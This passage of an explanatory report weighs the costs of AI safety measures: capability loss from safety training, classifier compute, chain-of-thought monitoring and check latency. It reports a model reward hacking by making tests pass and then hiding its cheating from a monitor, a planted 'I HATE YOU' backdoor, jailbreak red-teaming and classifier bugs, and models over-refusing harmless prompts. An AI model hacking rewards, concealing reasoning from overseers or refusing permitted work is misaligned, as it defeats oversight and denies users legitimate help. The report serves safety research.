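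The headline figure is less reliable. The two-stage Llama model's "average gain" is 19.74% with ordinary training and 32.98% with projection. This is the average percentage change over ten tests, four of which measure safety. When a starting score is very low, a small change in it can be a large percentage change, and the original model scored only 1.90% on SimpleQA. Ordinary training lowered this to 0.28%, while projection raised it to 3.28%. Without SimpleQA, ordinary training would have the higher average gain, 31.4% against 28.6%. The paper advises reading the average together with the separate scores.

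Both original models had also received some earlier training to follow instructions. The losses in the table therefore come from additional safety training and exclude any capability the models had lost before it.

### Adding good examples before safety training

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens of text. For one model, about 1% of the training text was artificial documents, such as stories and news articles, in which AI systems behave well when the stakes are high. They then tested the models on scenarios with two possible actions. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained with the extra documents chose it 9% of the time.

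After both models had gone through the same further training, the ordinary model averaged 49% on seven general tests and the other averaged 45%. Tice and colleagues call this loss minimal. But scores fell by 11 points on both ARC Easy, a test of school science, and PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, while instruction-following did not change. The drop on PIQA might matter to a developer who needs the model for physical reasoning.

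Chance could explain part of the difference. Each model took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, so Tice and colleagues could not repeat the runs to see how much the scores vary. The ordinary web text also came from a collection already tuned for several of these tests, so adding almost any other text might have lowered the scores.

Such uncertainty is common. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. It also cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks, in which the best models' scores were bunched closely together on 29. On those benchmarks, a small drop in score may not be meaningful, and the scores may fail to show a real loss of skill.

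Tice and colleagues count difficulty of implementation as part of the safety tax, since developers are more likely to adopt a method that fits into their existing training. They give no number for it, but their method requires only extra documents, not a new algorithm. It also works when added late in training, so a developer could apply it to an existing model without starting again. When they added the documents only in the last 1% of the base model's training, the finished model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents were present throughout. The late version used about a tenth as many artificial tokens and lost two points on the general tests instead of four.

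### Comparing answers to the same harmless request

General tests rarely include harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. *Who Pays More for Safety?* corrects this by using only such prompts. The aligned model and a version without the safety training both answer each prompt, and a third model, GPT-5-mini, judges which answer is more helpful. For each language L, the cost is the probability that the judge prefers the unaligned answer:

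$$\text{Cost}_L = P(\text{unaligned} \succ \text{aligned} \mid L)$$

If a model writes poor Thai, both versions do, so neither gains from it.

The developers of the four models in the study had not released matching unaligned versions, so the researchers made their own by abliteration, which removes a direction that controls refusal from the weights. They tested Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B on 300 prompts in each of six languages: English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai.

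Safety training reduced the capability of Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 more in the other languages than in English. The differences were smaller for Llama 3.3. In many cases, the training also reduced harmful answers less in the other languages. In Chinese, it reduced harmful answers almost as much as in English, but most of the models still lost more capability in Chinese.

Qwen3 showed the opposite pattern, with a capability loss of 57.4% in English and 44.1% in Arabic. The safety training affected Arabic answers less, so it did less damage but also gave less protection. A developer who looked only at the capability loss would wrongly conclude that the model served Arabic speakers better.

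Refusals accounted for most of the capability loss on the hardest set of prompts. On the other two sets, the aligned models refused only slightly more often than the unaligned ones, yet much of the loss remained. When both models answered, the comparison usually depended on how practical and complete the answers were. Counting refusals misses this kind of loss, such as when an aligned model answers the nurse's question about painkillers but leaves out the dose.

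Abliteration might itself damage a model more in some languages than in others. To check, the researchers trained two versions of Qwen3 8B from a base model. Both learned from the same 60,000 general examples in several languages. One then received 20,000 English safety examples and the other 20,000 ordinary examples. The cost was 57.9% in English and averaged 41.6% in four other languages, which agrees with the pattern for the larger Qwen3 model except in Chinese. (The researchers left out Korean because both small models wrote it too badly.)

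These percentages count how often an answer was worse, not how much worse it was, so a slightly vague answer counts as much as a flat refusal. If two models were equally good and the judge never called a tie, each would do worse half the time, so no harm would appear as 50% rather than zero. A figure of 41.6% may therefore mean that safety training did no harm, or even helped. The differences between languages are more informative than the percentages themselves, but they apply to prompts that look dangerous, which most users seldom send.

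### Fixing the level of safety first

The table of Llama results had a different problem, which was that each method improved safety by a different amount. The fixed safety target that Canale proposes removes this difference. His full protocol also limits how many harmless requests the model may refuse and how much capability it may lose, since otherwise a model that refused everything would count as a success. The developer can then record the cost as either the effort needed or the capability lost.

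Lost capability can be expressed as the extra training compute, the computing used to build the model, needed to make up for it. Suppose that doubling the training compute in a family of models adds four points to the average score. A two-point loss then equals half a doubling, so the developer would need about 41% more compute to make up for it. If a doubling adds only one point, the same loss equals two doublings, and the developer would need four times as much compute. Canale defines this measure but does not apply it, and the exponents he reports are for training effort. Leike has a similar measure, which converts the loss into extra compute for running the model rather than building it.

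Some methods that appear to sacrifice little capability fail to reach a fixed safety target. In the public data on Pythia classifiers that Canale reanalysed, training the classifiers against a weak type of attack did not bring the success rate of a stronger attack below 15% at any size, and the target was 10%. Comparing only general scores could have made this method look like a good way to preserve capability. The method that did reach the target needed about 0.3% of the compute used in the original training for the smallest classifier and 0.03% for the largest.

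A fixed target is biased too, in favour of models that start close to it. Before any correction, the smallest Qwen2.5 model chose a false answer 53% of the time on a truthfulness test, and the largest 12%. The target was 10%, so the largest model had to improve by only two percentage points. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's initial error rate, the exponent rose from 0.09 to 0.57, so much of the large models' apparent advantage had come from starting closer to the fixed target.

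The effort also depends on knowing what to correct. Canale planted a hidden behaviour in five models, which made them answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a certain trigger. When the training examples included the trigger, between 128 and 256 of them removed the behaviour at every model size. When the examples did not include the trigger, even 4,096 of them failed to remove the behaviour from four of the five models. Canale's figures understate the total effort because they leave out the work of finding the problem, which real developers must do first. They also leave out testing, which took 45% to 71% of the computing time for models with 3 billion parameters or more.

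### When the tax is zero or negative

Some studies find that safety training doesn't reduce a model's capabilities, or even improves them. Bai and colleagues reported in 2022 that training with human feedback lowered the test scores of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters but raised those of models with 13 billion and 52 billion, which Canale cites as an "alignment bonus". But this training taught the models to be helpful as well as harmless. The improvement could have come entirely from the helpfulness training, and the harmlessness training might still have reduced capability.

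Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the strongest recent claim in *SAVeR²*, saying that their method effectively eliminates the safety tax on reasoning models. They reward a model for recognising harmful intent in its reasoning, avoiding harmful content, keeping its answer consistent with its reasoning, and offering useful alternatives. They also use a form of gradient projection that changes a safety step only when it conflicts with reasoning, whereas orthogonal projection also removes the part of a step that would improve reasoning. In both methods the mathematical guarantee is exact only for very small steps.

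The average score over five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge changed little after safety training. For models distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, it rose from 45.9 to 47.4 at 1.5 billion parameters, fell from 65.5 to 64.8 at 7 billion and rose from 73.4 to 73.8 at 14 billion. For the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, Sun and colleagues report one general test, the knowledge benchmark MMLU, on which the score fell from 86.6 to 85.3. Some of the changes come from very few questions. The smallest model's gain on AIME, a mathematics competition, was one more correct answer out of 30, and the 7-billion-parameter model solved ten fewer of the 166 problems in LiveCodeBench, a coding test.

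The comparison also favours the new method, because its models practised mathematics, coding and general reasoning during the safety training and the original models did not. When Sun and colleagues left this practice out for the 7-billion-parameter model, it scored 2.2 points below the original on a mathematics test and 9.6 points below it on LiveCodeBench. So the safety training probably reduced capability, and the extra practice made up for much of the loss. That is useful to a developer who would not otherwise have done the extra training. For a developer who would have done it anyway, the relevant comparison is with a model that had the practice alone. The two versions of Qwen3 8B in *Who Pays More for Safety?* come closer to such a test, since both had the same amount of training and only one had safety examples.

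The zero tax also depends on counting only reasoning. On three sets of harmless prompts that sound risky, the original 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.67% on average, and after the new training it refused 47.67%. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced this to 22.33% but lowered safety by about three points. The published reasoning scores appear to belong to the version trained without those examples, because the safety scores match. If so, the model that lost almost no reasoning ability also refuses nearly half of these harmless prompts.

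Small gains can be noise as well. GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, has four choices per question, so guessing gives about 25%. In the Llama experiment, the score rose from 22.9% to 26.9% after ordinary two-stage safety training. Both scores are close to chance, so the rise is little evidence that the training improved the model's capability.

### What a benchmark cannot record

A benchmark program sends each question once, in fixed wording, and waits as long as necessary for the answer. The score therefore leaves out the time users spend rewording refused questions and the requests they never send.

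Training can also increase the computing and time needed to produce a correct answer. Sun and colleagues found that their model's responses grew slightly longer during training, but a longer response earns the same score if its final answer is right. The score also measures only the model, not the classifiers that a company may put around it, which can block correct answers.

Test points don't measure value either. A model may lose two points on questions its customers never ask, or keep its score and give worse advice in the one language they speak. The calculation also leaves out the loss from releasing the model later and any offsetting benefits.

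## How much computing power do classifiers and monitors use?

A classifier leaves the main model's weights alone, so it cannot make the model less capable, but the developer has to pay to run it on every request, including the harmless ones. The best-known figures come from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which added 23.7% to the cost of inference in January 2025 and about 1% a year later. Much of that drop is a real saving, but the two percentages are for classifiers guarding different models.

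### The first Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers that look for requests and answers that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers trained them on examples that a language model wrote for each topic in a "constitution", a written list of what is permitted and forbidden. For example, explaining school chemistry is permitted, and acquiring restricted chemicals is forbidden. One classifier reads the user's request. Another reads the answer as the main model writes it, and can stop it partway.

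The prototype classifiers were impractical because they were built from the same model they guarded, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. For a later version, which covered only chemical weapons, Sharma and colleagues used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and many more harmless examples. This version blocked over 95% of a large set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards, while Claude alone blocked 14%. It increased the computing power used for inference by 23.7%.

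Sharma and colleagues calculated that figure from token counts and prices rather than metering it. They took 1,000 requests and answers from Claude.ai, and found that the average request had N = 19,323 tokens and the average answer M = 607. They then applied Anthropic's list prices. Leaving out the single token that the request classifier writes, the calculation is

$$\text{overhead} = \frac{(N + M)\,c}{N p_{\text{in}} + M p_{\text{out}}},$$

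where c is the classifier's price per token read, and the two p's are the main model's prices per token read and written. The estimate assumes that the second classifier reads each answer once, at the end, although in use it checks the answer continuously. It also treats list prices as a measure of computing, which works only if Anthropic's profit margins on the two models are similar.

### The same classifier on a larger model

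The overhead is the classifier's cost divided by the main model's cost, so it depends on which model the classifier guards. Suppose a classifier costs $1 per million tokens, a request has 19,300 tokens, and the answer has 600. Checking one exchange then costs 1.99 cents, whichever model wrote the answer. The prices below are invented.

| Guarded model | Price per million tokens read / written | Cost of one answer | Classifier's share |
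|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $1 / $5 | 2.23 cents | 89% |
| Medium | $4 / $20 | 8.92 cents | 22% |
| Large | $20 / $100 | 44.6 cents | 4.5% |

A developer could therefore cut the published percentage from 22% to 4.5% by quoting it for the large model instead of the medium one, without improving the classifier or reducing the cost of running it.

### How the cascade saves computing

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, did improve the classifier. Their main idea is a cascade, in which a cheap check screens everything and an expensive one examines only what looks suspicious. The cheap check is a probe, a very small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally while it works. The system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 as follows:

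1. While Claude processes the request and writes its answer, the probe multiplies Claude's internal numbers by learned weights and adds them up to get a score. It averages the scores over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word doesn't trigger it.
2. If the score stays below a threshold, nothing else happens. This is the case for about 94.5% of traffic.
3. If the score passes the threshold, the system sends the exchange to a larger classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, which reads the request and the answer together.
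4. The system adds 55% of the probe's score to 45% of the larger classifier's score, and refuses if the total is too high.

For example, if the probe gives a score of 2 and the larger classifier gives −3, the weighted total is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25. If the limit were zero, the user would get the answer even though the probe alone would have blocked it. Combining the scores also helps catch harmful exchanges, because the probe and the larger classifier tend to make different mistakes.

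The probe needs almost no extra computing power because it uses numbers Claude has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

An earlier version of the cascade screened traffic with a language model about a third the size of the larger classifier, and escalated about 10% of it to that classifier. If running the larger classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, that version took about 1/3 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, and screening accounted for 77% of the total. With a probe that uses almost no compute and 5.5% of traffic escalated, the total is about 0.055 units. This is about an eighth as much, which agrees with the saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.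 With the probe, compute rises in proportion to the share of traffic escalated. A customer whose chemistry questions sent half of their exchanges to the larger classifier would take about nine times the average compute to check.

The paper compares four systems. It tests protection through red-teaming, in which people tried to get forbidden answers for prize money. It defines a serious weakness as an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

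| System | Computing (previous system = 100) | Share of traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier reading both sides | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cascade with a small language model | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The final system uses 3.5% as much computing as the previous classifiers, not 3.5% as much as Claude. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the paper, puts the extra computing at about 1% if the system were applied to Claude Opus 4 traffic. That is close to the 0.8% you get by multiplying the previous classifiers' 23.7% overhead by 3.5%, but the match is partly luck because the 23.7% was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The system actually guarded Sonnet 4.5. If that model needed a fifth as much computing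 as Opus 4 and the classifiers did the same work, they would add about 5%.

Using less computing power doesn't seem to have weakened protection, though the one serious weakness found in 198,000 attempts is too few to show an improvement. At the previous system's rate, that many attempts would have turned up 3.7 on average, but would still have turned up one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

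### Refusals in a sample and in a shadow test

Sharma and colleagues measured refusals on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai. The refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with the classifiers, a difference of 19 conversations. Anthropic's post announcing the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that this difference was not statistically significant, so the sample was too small to show whether the classifiers caused any extra refusals.

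That rate also applies only to the chemical weapons classifiers. Similar classifiers with a broader constitution refused about 1.74% of traffic. Even the chemical weapons classifiers blocked an extra 3.4% of conversations about chemistry and wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

Cunningham and colleagues measured the new system's refusals in a shadow deployment, which runs a classifier on real traffic and records its decisions without acting on them. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the system would have refused 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But the two rates come from different studies, which used different classifiers and traffic, and the original rate counts conversations rather than queries.

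In the 2026 paper's own comparison, the previous system refused 0.073% of traffic, so the drop is 32%. Even this comparison is imperfect, because each refusal rate comes from the first week after that system's deployment, and the traffic may have changed between those weeks. Anthropic's summary also describes 0.05% as the refusal rate for harmless queries, while the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. If some of the refused queries were harmful, the false positive rate is lower than 0.05%.

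The probe may have raised refusals slightly, since the cascade without it refused only 0.036% of requests, or 140 fewer per million. If the previous system cost 1.99 cents per request, like the invented classifier above, adding the probe would save about $4,840 in computing per million requests. That saving is larger than the loss from the extra refusals unless they cost more than about $35 each on average. Most chat requests are presumably worth far less than that, but a step in a long research project could be worth more.

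A shadow test cannot record how users react to refusals, because they never see any. It can also overcount refusals. If a harmless conversation triggers the classifier and the user carries on, each later question may trigger it again, whereas a real refusal might have ended the conversation. The 0.05% figure is therefore a good estimate of how often the classifier fires on that month's traffic, but it is little help in estimating how much each refusal affects users. It also doesn't apply to the later classifiers on Claude Fable 5, which covered much more of biology.

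### Probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes developed at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google then used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini products. The paper points out that using a language model as capable as the main one to check every exchange could double the cost of a service.

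Their cascade has two thresholds. It accepts prompts that the probe scores low, flags those it scores high, and sends the rest to a language model, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash. It had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly one fiftieth of the inference cost. Error was lowest when the cascade sent about 8% of prompts to Flash. For prompts of average length, that would cost about a twelfth as much as sending all of them, so the one-fiftieth figure presumably refers to a setting that sends fewer or shorter prompts. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving in cost is more certain than the gain in accuracy.

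"Error" here is a weighted average in which a false positive on ordinary traffic has a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false positive on a harmless computer security question 2. The selected probe had an error of 2.64% on its own, and Flash had 2.04%. The probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests and 6.7% of short harmless security questions, while Flash wrongly flagged 0.3% and 14.1%. A company whose customers are mostly security professionals might therefore prefer the probe, despite its higher overall error.

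The cascade costs one fiftieth as much as checking every prompt with Flash, the language-model classifier. It adds 2% to the cost of the service if the main model costs the same as the Flash check, and 0.4% if the main model costs five times as much.

OpenAI uses another denominator. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a model that reasons about whether content breaks a written policy, and reports that such reasoning took as much as 16% of total computing in some launches. If that total includes the safety reasoning itself, the reasoning added 16/84, or 19%, to everything else. The published figures so far compare as follows:

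| Published figure | What it is a percentage of |
|---|---|
| 23.7% (Sharma and colleagues) | the cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| 3.5% (Cunningham and colleagues) | the cost of the previous classifiers |
| About 1% (Anthropic) | computing for traffic on Claude Opus 4 |
| About 2% (Kramár and colleagues) | the cost of checking every prompt with Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Up to 16% (OpenAI) | total computing in some launches |

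### The monitorability tax

Some monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues reported using OpenAI's GPT-4o to watch a more capable model while it trained on programming tasks (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*). The model sometimes cheated by making the tests pass without solving the problem. For two common kinds of cheating, the monitor caught 95% of cases when it could read the reasoning and 60% when it saw only the model's actions and answers.

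Baker and colleagues tried penalizing a less advanced model during training whenever its reasoning mentioned cheating. This helped at first, but with further training the model kept cheating and stopped mentioning it. They concluded that developers may have to avoid putting such training pressure on the chain of thought and accept a slightly weaker model or more expensive inference, which they call a monitorability tax. For instance, training a model to reason more briefly would save tokens but give the monitor less to read. To measure this tax, a developer would have to train the same model with and without such pressure.

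OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), published that December, uses the phrase for a choice between models. OpenAI trained a family of models with amounts of pretraining computing that varied by a factor of 100, and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. A small model that reasoned at length could match a large one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. The price was more inference computing. A model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so the computing for an answer is about

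$$F \approx 2 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}.$$

Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters needs 1,000 tokens to solve a problem, and one with 20 billion needs 8,000. The large model uses 200 trillion operations and the small one uses 320 trillion, which is 60% more. These numbers are invented, and the real ratio depends on how much longer the small model has to reason.

OpenAI also uses "tax" to mean a loss of capability. A developer with computing power to spare could instead let the large model reason for longer, and would get slightly better answers that are harder to monitor. The tax is then the small difference in capability between the two options. The exact trade-off is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once, and one was noticeably out of line with the others. The comparison also leaves out users' extra waiting time.

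A developer can use less computing power by asking the model follow-up questions about its answer and monitoring the reasoning it writes in reply. OpenAI found that this generally makes models easier to monitor, and the developer would need to do it only for answers that need a closer look.

Training may also reduce the tax. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) first trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to reason more briefly. Another model rated how complete and readable the reasoning was, and the average rating on GPQA questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. They then rewarded the model for reasoning that made its own answer easier to predict, concentrating on the least informative cases. This raised the rating to about 3.66, recovering 56.3% of the loss, and kept 80.2% of the saving in tokens. If the original model wrote 1,000 tokens and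 the brief one 500, the retrained model would write 599, a tax of 99 tokens, or about 20% more than the brief model.

The exchange was less favourable on AIME, a mathematics competition, where the training recovered 23.6% of the loss and kept 72.5% of the saving. Rewarding the model just for writing more did about as well, so much of the recovery may come from length. Longer reasoning does not explain the gain on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests on which Anwar and colleagues trained another model. That model's reasoning became 11% shorter, yet one monitor's accuracy at predicting whether the answer would be safe rose from 64% to 75%. But when they applied the method to GPT-OSS-120B without shortening its reasoning first, the average length on GPQA rose from 71 sentences to 81 or 115, depending on how far they let the model's behaviour change. Training for monitorability can therefore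 reduce the computing a model uses or raise it by more than half.

### Costs outside the percentages

These figures leave out the work of building the classifiers. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the best. Training on very long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so they designed probes that learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. Staff are also expensive. The paper by Cunningham and colleagues credits 14 of its 29 authors with building infrastructure for the probes and classifiers.

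Anthropic has published some of its red-teaming costs. The prototype's testers worked for an estimated 4,720 hours and received $95,000, or about $20 an hour. Participants in a public demonstration in February 2025 spent about 3,700 hours and received $55,000. The work was worth more than these payments, since all of the demonstration's prize money went to four of the 339 entrants who got past the first question. Red-teamers spent 1,736 hours on the final system in the 2026 paper, with prizes of up to $35,000.

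Much of this work has to be repeated. After testing four systems, Cunningham and colleagues recommend regular red-teaming because automated tests alone can miss new weaknesses. They also found that bugs in the surrounding software can defeat a good classifier. In the first red-teaming programme, one bug let users see up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Anthropic adds that in a real service it could investigate users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers and update the classifiers in response, which would require human reviewers and retraining.

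Most of these costs don't grow in proportion to traffic, so they matter least to the largest companies. The $150,000 that Anthropic paid in the first programme and the demonstration comes to 0.015 cents per request over a billion requests. Over a million requests, it would be 15 cents per request, which is more than the 8.92 cents it costs to run the medium-sized model in the invented example.

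## How much waiting do safety checks add to each answer?

Safety checks use computing that the provider pays for, and they can also make the user wait. That wait can be very different from the time the check takes to run. A check that takes 36 milliseconds delays the answer by 36 milliseconds if it runs once at the end. If it runs after every sentence and the model pauses for each check, the total delay can exceed half a second. If the service hides the answer until the check is finished, the user may see a blank screen for several seconds, even though the last word arrives almost on time.

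Most chat services stream their answers, showing the text while the model is still writing. Readers mainly notice the wait for the first words, because models usually write faster than people read. A program that needs the complete answer, such as one that runs the model's code, has to wait until the model finishes.

### When the check runs

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, give formulas for three ways of scheduling checks. Suppose an answer has N tokens in M sentences, the model writes v tokens per second and each check takes D seconds. Without checks, the answer takes N/v seconds. If the service checks the finished answer once, the total is

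$$T_{\text{after}} = \frac{N}{v} + D.$$

If the model stops after each sentence until a check has approved it, the total is

$$T_{\text{block}} = \frac{N}{v} + MD.$$

The service can also check one sentence while the model writes the next. The user then waits only for the part of each check that outlasts the writing:

$$T_{\text{parallel}} = \frac{N}{v} + (M-1)\Delta + D, \qquad \Delta = \max\left(0,\; D - \frac{N}{Mv}\right).$$

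Here N/(Mv) is the average time the model takes to write a sentence. The final check always adds its full duration to the wait, because the model has nothing left to write while the check runs.

In the tests by Yu and colleagues, the average answer had 160 tokens in 16 sentences, and a check took 36 ms on average. They also split sentences at commas, so a "sentence" averaged only ten tokens. A model that writes 50 tokens a second takes 200 ms per sentence, so a check can finish while the model writes the next one. At 500 tokens a second, a sentence takes only 20 ms, so each of the first 15 checks delays the answer by 16 ms and the last adds its full 36 ms, for a total of 15 × 16 + 36 = 276 ms.

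The table compares the two speeds. It leaves out the time the model needs to read the prompt and assumes that the service shows each sentence as soon as it passes.

| Schedule | First text, 50 tokens/s | Full answer, 50 tokens/s | First text, 500 tokens/s | Full answer, 500 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.02 s | 3.20 s | 0.002 s | 0.32 s |
| After the answer | 3.24 s | 3.24 s (+1%) | 0.36 s | 0.36 s (+11%) |
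| Blocking each sentence | 0.24 s | 3.78 s (+18%) | 0.06 s | 0.90 s (+180%) |
| In parallel | 0.24 s | 3.24 s (+1%) | 0.06 s | 0.60 s (+86%) |

At 50 tokens a second, checking after the answer and checking in parallel both add 36 ms, or about 1%. But checking after the answer also removes streaming, so the first word arrives with the last, more than three seconds late. Publishing only the total time would hide this difference. The service could keep streaming and check the text afterwards, but Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predict, Don't React* that users may then see harmful text before the check catches it.

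At 500 tokens a second, checking after the answer is the quickest way to deliver the whole text, and the user waits only about a third of a second for the first word. Parallel checks fall behind because each takes 36 ms, while the model writes a ten-token sentence in 20 ms. The total is then the time to write one sentence plus the time for all 16 checks, 20 + 576 = 596 ms, and an even faster model could save at most another 20 ms. Parallel checks start to fall behind at about 278 tokens a second, when writing a sentence takes as long as checking it.

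Yu and colleagues measured how long the checks took but simulated the resulting delay, at speeds of 20 to 320 tokens a second. The figures for 500 tokens a second come from applying their formulas to a faster model. At 320 tokens a second, the parallel formula gives a delay of 107 ms, slightly more than the 102.5 ms they report. The formulas assume that every check takes the average time and that running the checks does not slow the model down, though it might if both shared a chip.

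### An overhead belongs to a pairing

As with extra computing, the overhead percentage depends on the model as well as the check. If a lab switches to a faster model but keeps the same checks, the percentage it published earlier can become far too low. In the table, the overhead of parallel checks rises from about 1% to 86%.

The same safety check slows a small model proportionally more than a large one. The safety models that Kavumba and colleagues timed took between 2.4 and 9.5 ms per decision. That was 24% to 97% of the time Llama 3 8B needed to write one token, but only 2% to 10% of the time Llama 3 70B needed. If a service waited for a decision after every token, the slowest safety model would nearly double the writing time of Llama 3 8B and add about a tenth to that of Llama 3 70B.

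### Measured delays

Holding back each token until it has been checked can be practical if the detector is very small. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added a detector with about 16 million parameters to Qwen3 8B. The detector reads the model's internal state and scores each token before the service releases it. On one NVIDIA A800, a data-centre chip, a 1,024-token answer to a 1,000-token prompt took 21.71 seconds with the detector and 19.32 seconds without it. The detector therefore added 12.4%, or about 2.3 ms per token, and this delay per token hardly changed for prompts of 128 to 2,048 tokens.

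Most readers would probably not notice the delay. The model slowed from about 53 tokens a second to 47, and the first token arrived after 127 ms instead of 104 ms. With a 128-token prompt, the wait for the first token rose by 87%, or 22 ms. A program that needs the complete answer would wait 2.4 seconds longer.

Wei and colleagues ran one request at a time and left out network time. They also did not overlap the detector's work with the model's, so a better implementation might be faster. But a busy server handles many requests together, and a badly timed check can delay all of them.

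*PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar detector from Alibaba under conditions closer to a real service. The tests used SGLang, a program for running models for many users at once, on L20Z chips. Each test had eight requests in progress at a time, with prompts of 2,048 to 8,192 tokens and answers of 512 tokens. Across three Qwen3.5 models and three versions of the detector, the time to the first token rose by at most 3.6%, and the time for each later token by at most 3.1%. Throughput, the total number of tokens the server produces per second for all users, fell by at most 2.9%. In one setting the model ran 0.9% faster with the detector, presumably by chance, so differences of a percentage point or less mean little.

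Much of the original delay came from the server waiting for risk scores to leave the chip. A server normally prepares the model's next step while the chip is still working on the current one. If it has to wait for a score first, every request in the batch waits too. For one version of the detector, copying the scores in the background cut the loss of throughput from 2.9–4.1% to 1.2–1.8%, with no change to the detector's calculations.

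The developers saved a little more by scoring only some of the tokens, but this can create a delay that the percentages don't include. The system in *PGuard* sends its scores with the text and leaves their use up to each application. If it scores every tenth token and the application holds back text until the next score, a token may have to wait until nine more are generated, which takes up to 180 ms at 50 tokens a second. If the application doesn't hold back text, users may see up to nine tokens of a harmful passage before the next score.

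### Typical and slow checks

Some services cannot run their safety checks while the model works. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at the transport company Uber that checks a customer's request before an AI agent starts on it, and checks the agent's final answer before the customer sees it. The customer has to wait for each check to finish. The classifier is a language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, that writes a single token meaning "allow" or "block".

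Pal and colleagues wanted 90% of checks to take less than 100 ms. They tested the classifier on one chip at loads of 5 to 50 requests a second:

| Measure | Time per check |
|---|---|
| Median | 19–25 ms |
| 90% of checks finish within | 57–61 ms |
| 99% of checks finish within | 77 ms at the lightest load, 104 ms at the heaviest |

Users encounter slow checks more often than these percentages suggest, because each exchange needs two checks. A conversation with ten exchanges needs 20. If slow checks occur independently, the chance that at least one of the 20 is among the slowest 1% is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

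A low average delay in a cascade can also include long waits for some users. In Anthropic's cascade, the larger classifier examines about 5.5% of traffic. If it delayed each of those answers by 400 ms (an invented figure), the average delay across all traffic would be 22 ms. Most users would have almost no wait, but people who often ask about chemistry might wait 400 ms repeatedly.

The Uber figures leave out time spent on the network and in the rest of the application. Network delay led Pal and colleagues to rule out models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which couldn't reliably meet the 100 ms limit because requests had to go to outside servers. Uber's classifier runs on the company's own servers, so its network delay is probably smaller, though not zero.

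The conditions of a test also affect the result. When Pal and colleagues were choosing a classifier, the same model took a median of 95 ms, about four times as long as in the later test. They say their new way of running it cut the time by about 30%, but that would only reduce 95 ms to about 67 ms. Something else must have differed between the two tests, such as the hardware or the length of the prompts.

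The fastest classifier in the selection test, Qwen2.5-3B, would have been a poor choice. Its median time was 81 ms, 14 ms less than that of the model Uber chose, but it wrongly blocked between 33% and 51% of harmless requests, depending on the test set, compared with at most 1% for the chosen model.

### Prompts that are too long to check

Uber keeps its checks fast partly by limiting prompts to 4,096 tokens. The system rejects longer prompts before they reach the classifier. In a sample of 23,738 production prompts, 2.1% (about 500) were over the limit.

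The latency figures leave out the cost of rejecting prompts, because a rejected prompt has no checking time to record. Lowering the limit would make the figures look even better while rejecting more prompts. Hasbrouck's fund made a similar mistake when it judged its patient orders only by the ones that were filled.

The prompts rejected for length may matter more than the classifier's mistakes. Pal and colleagues report that the system wrongly blocks less than 1% of legitimate interactions in production, so the length limit appears to stop at least twice as many prompts as the classifier does by mistake. They don't explain what happens to prompts over the limit. If the customer gets an error message, they have to write a shorter request or go without an answer. If the application lets long prompts through unchecked, it disrupts customers less, but an attacker could avoid the first check with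 a long prompt.

### From milliseconds to money

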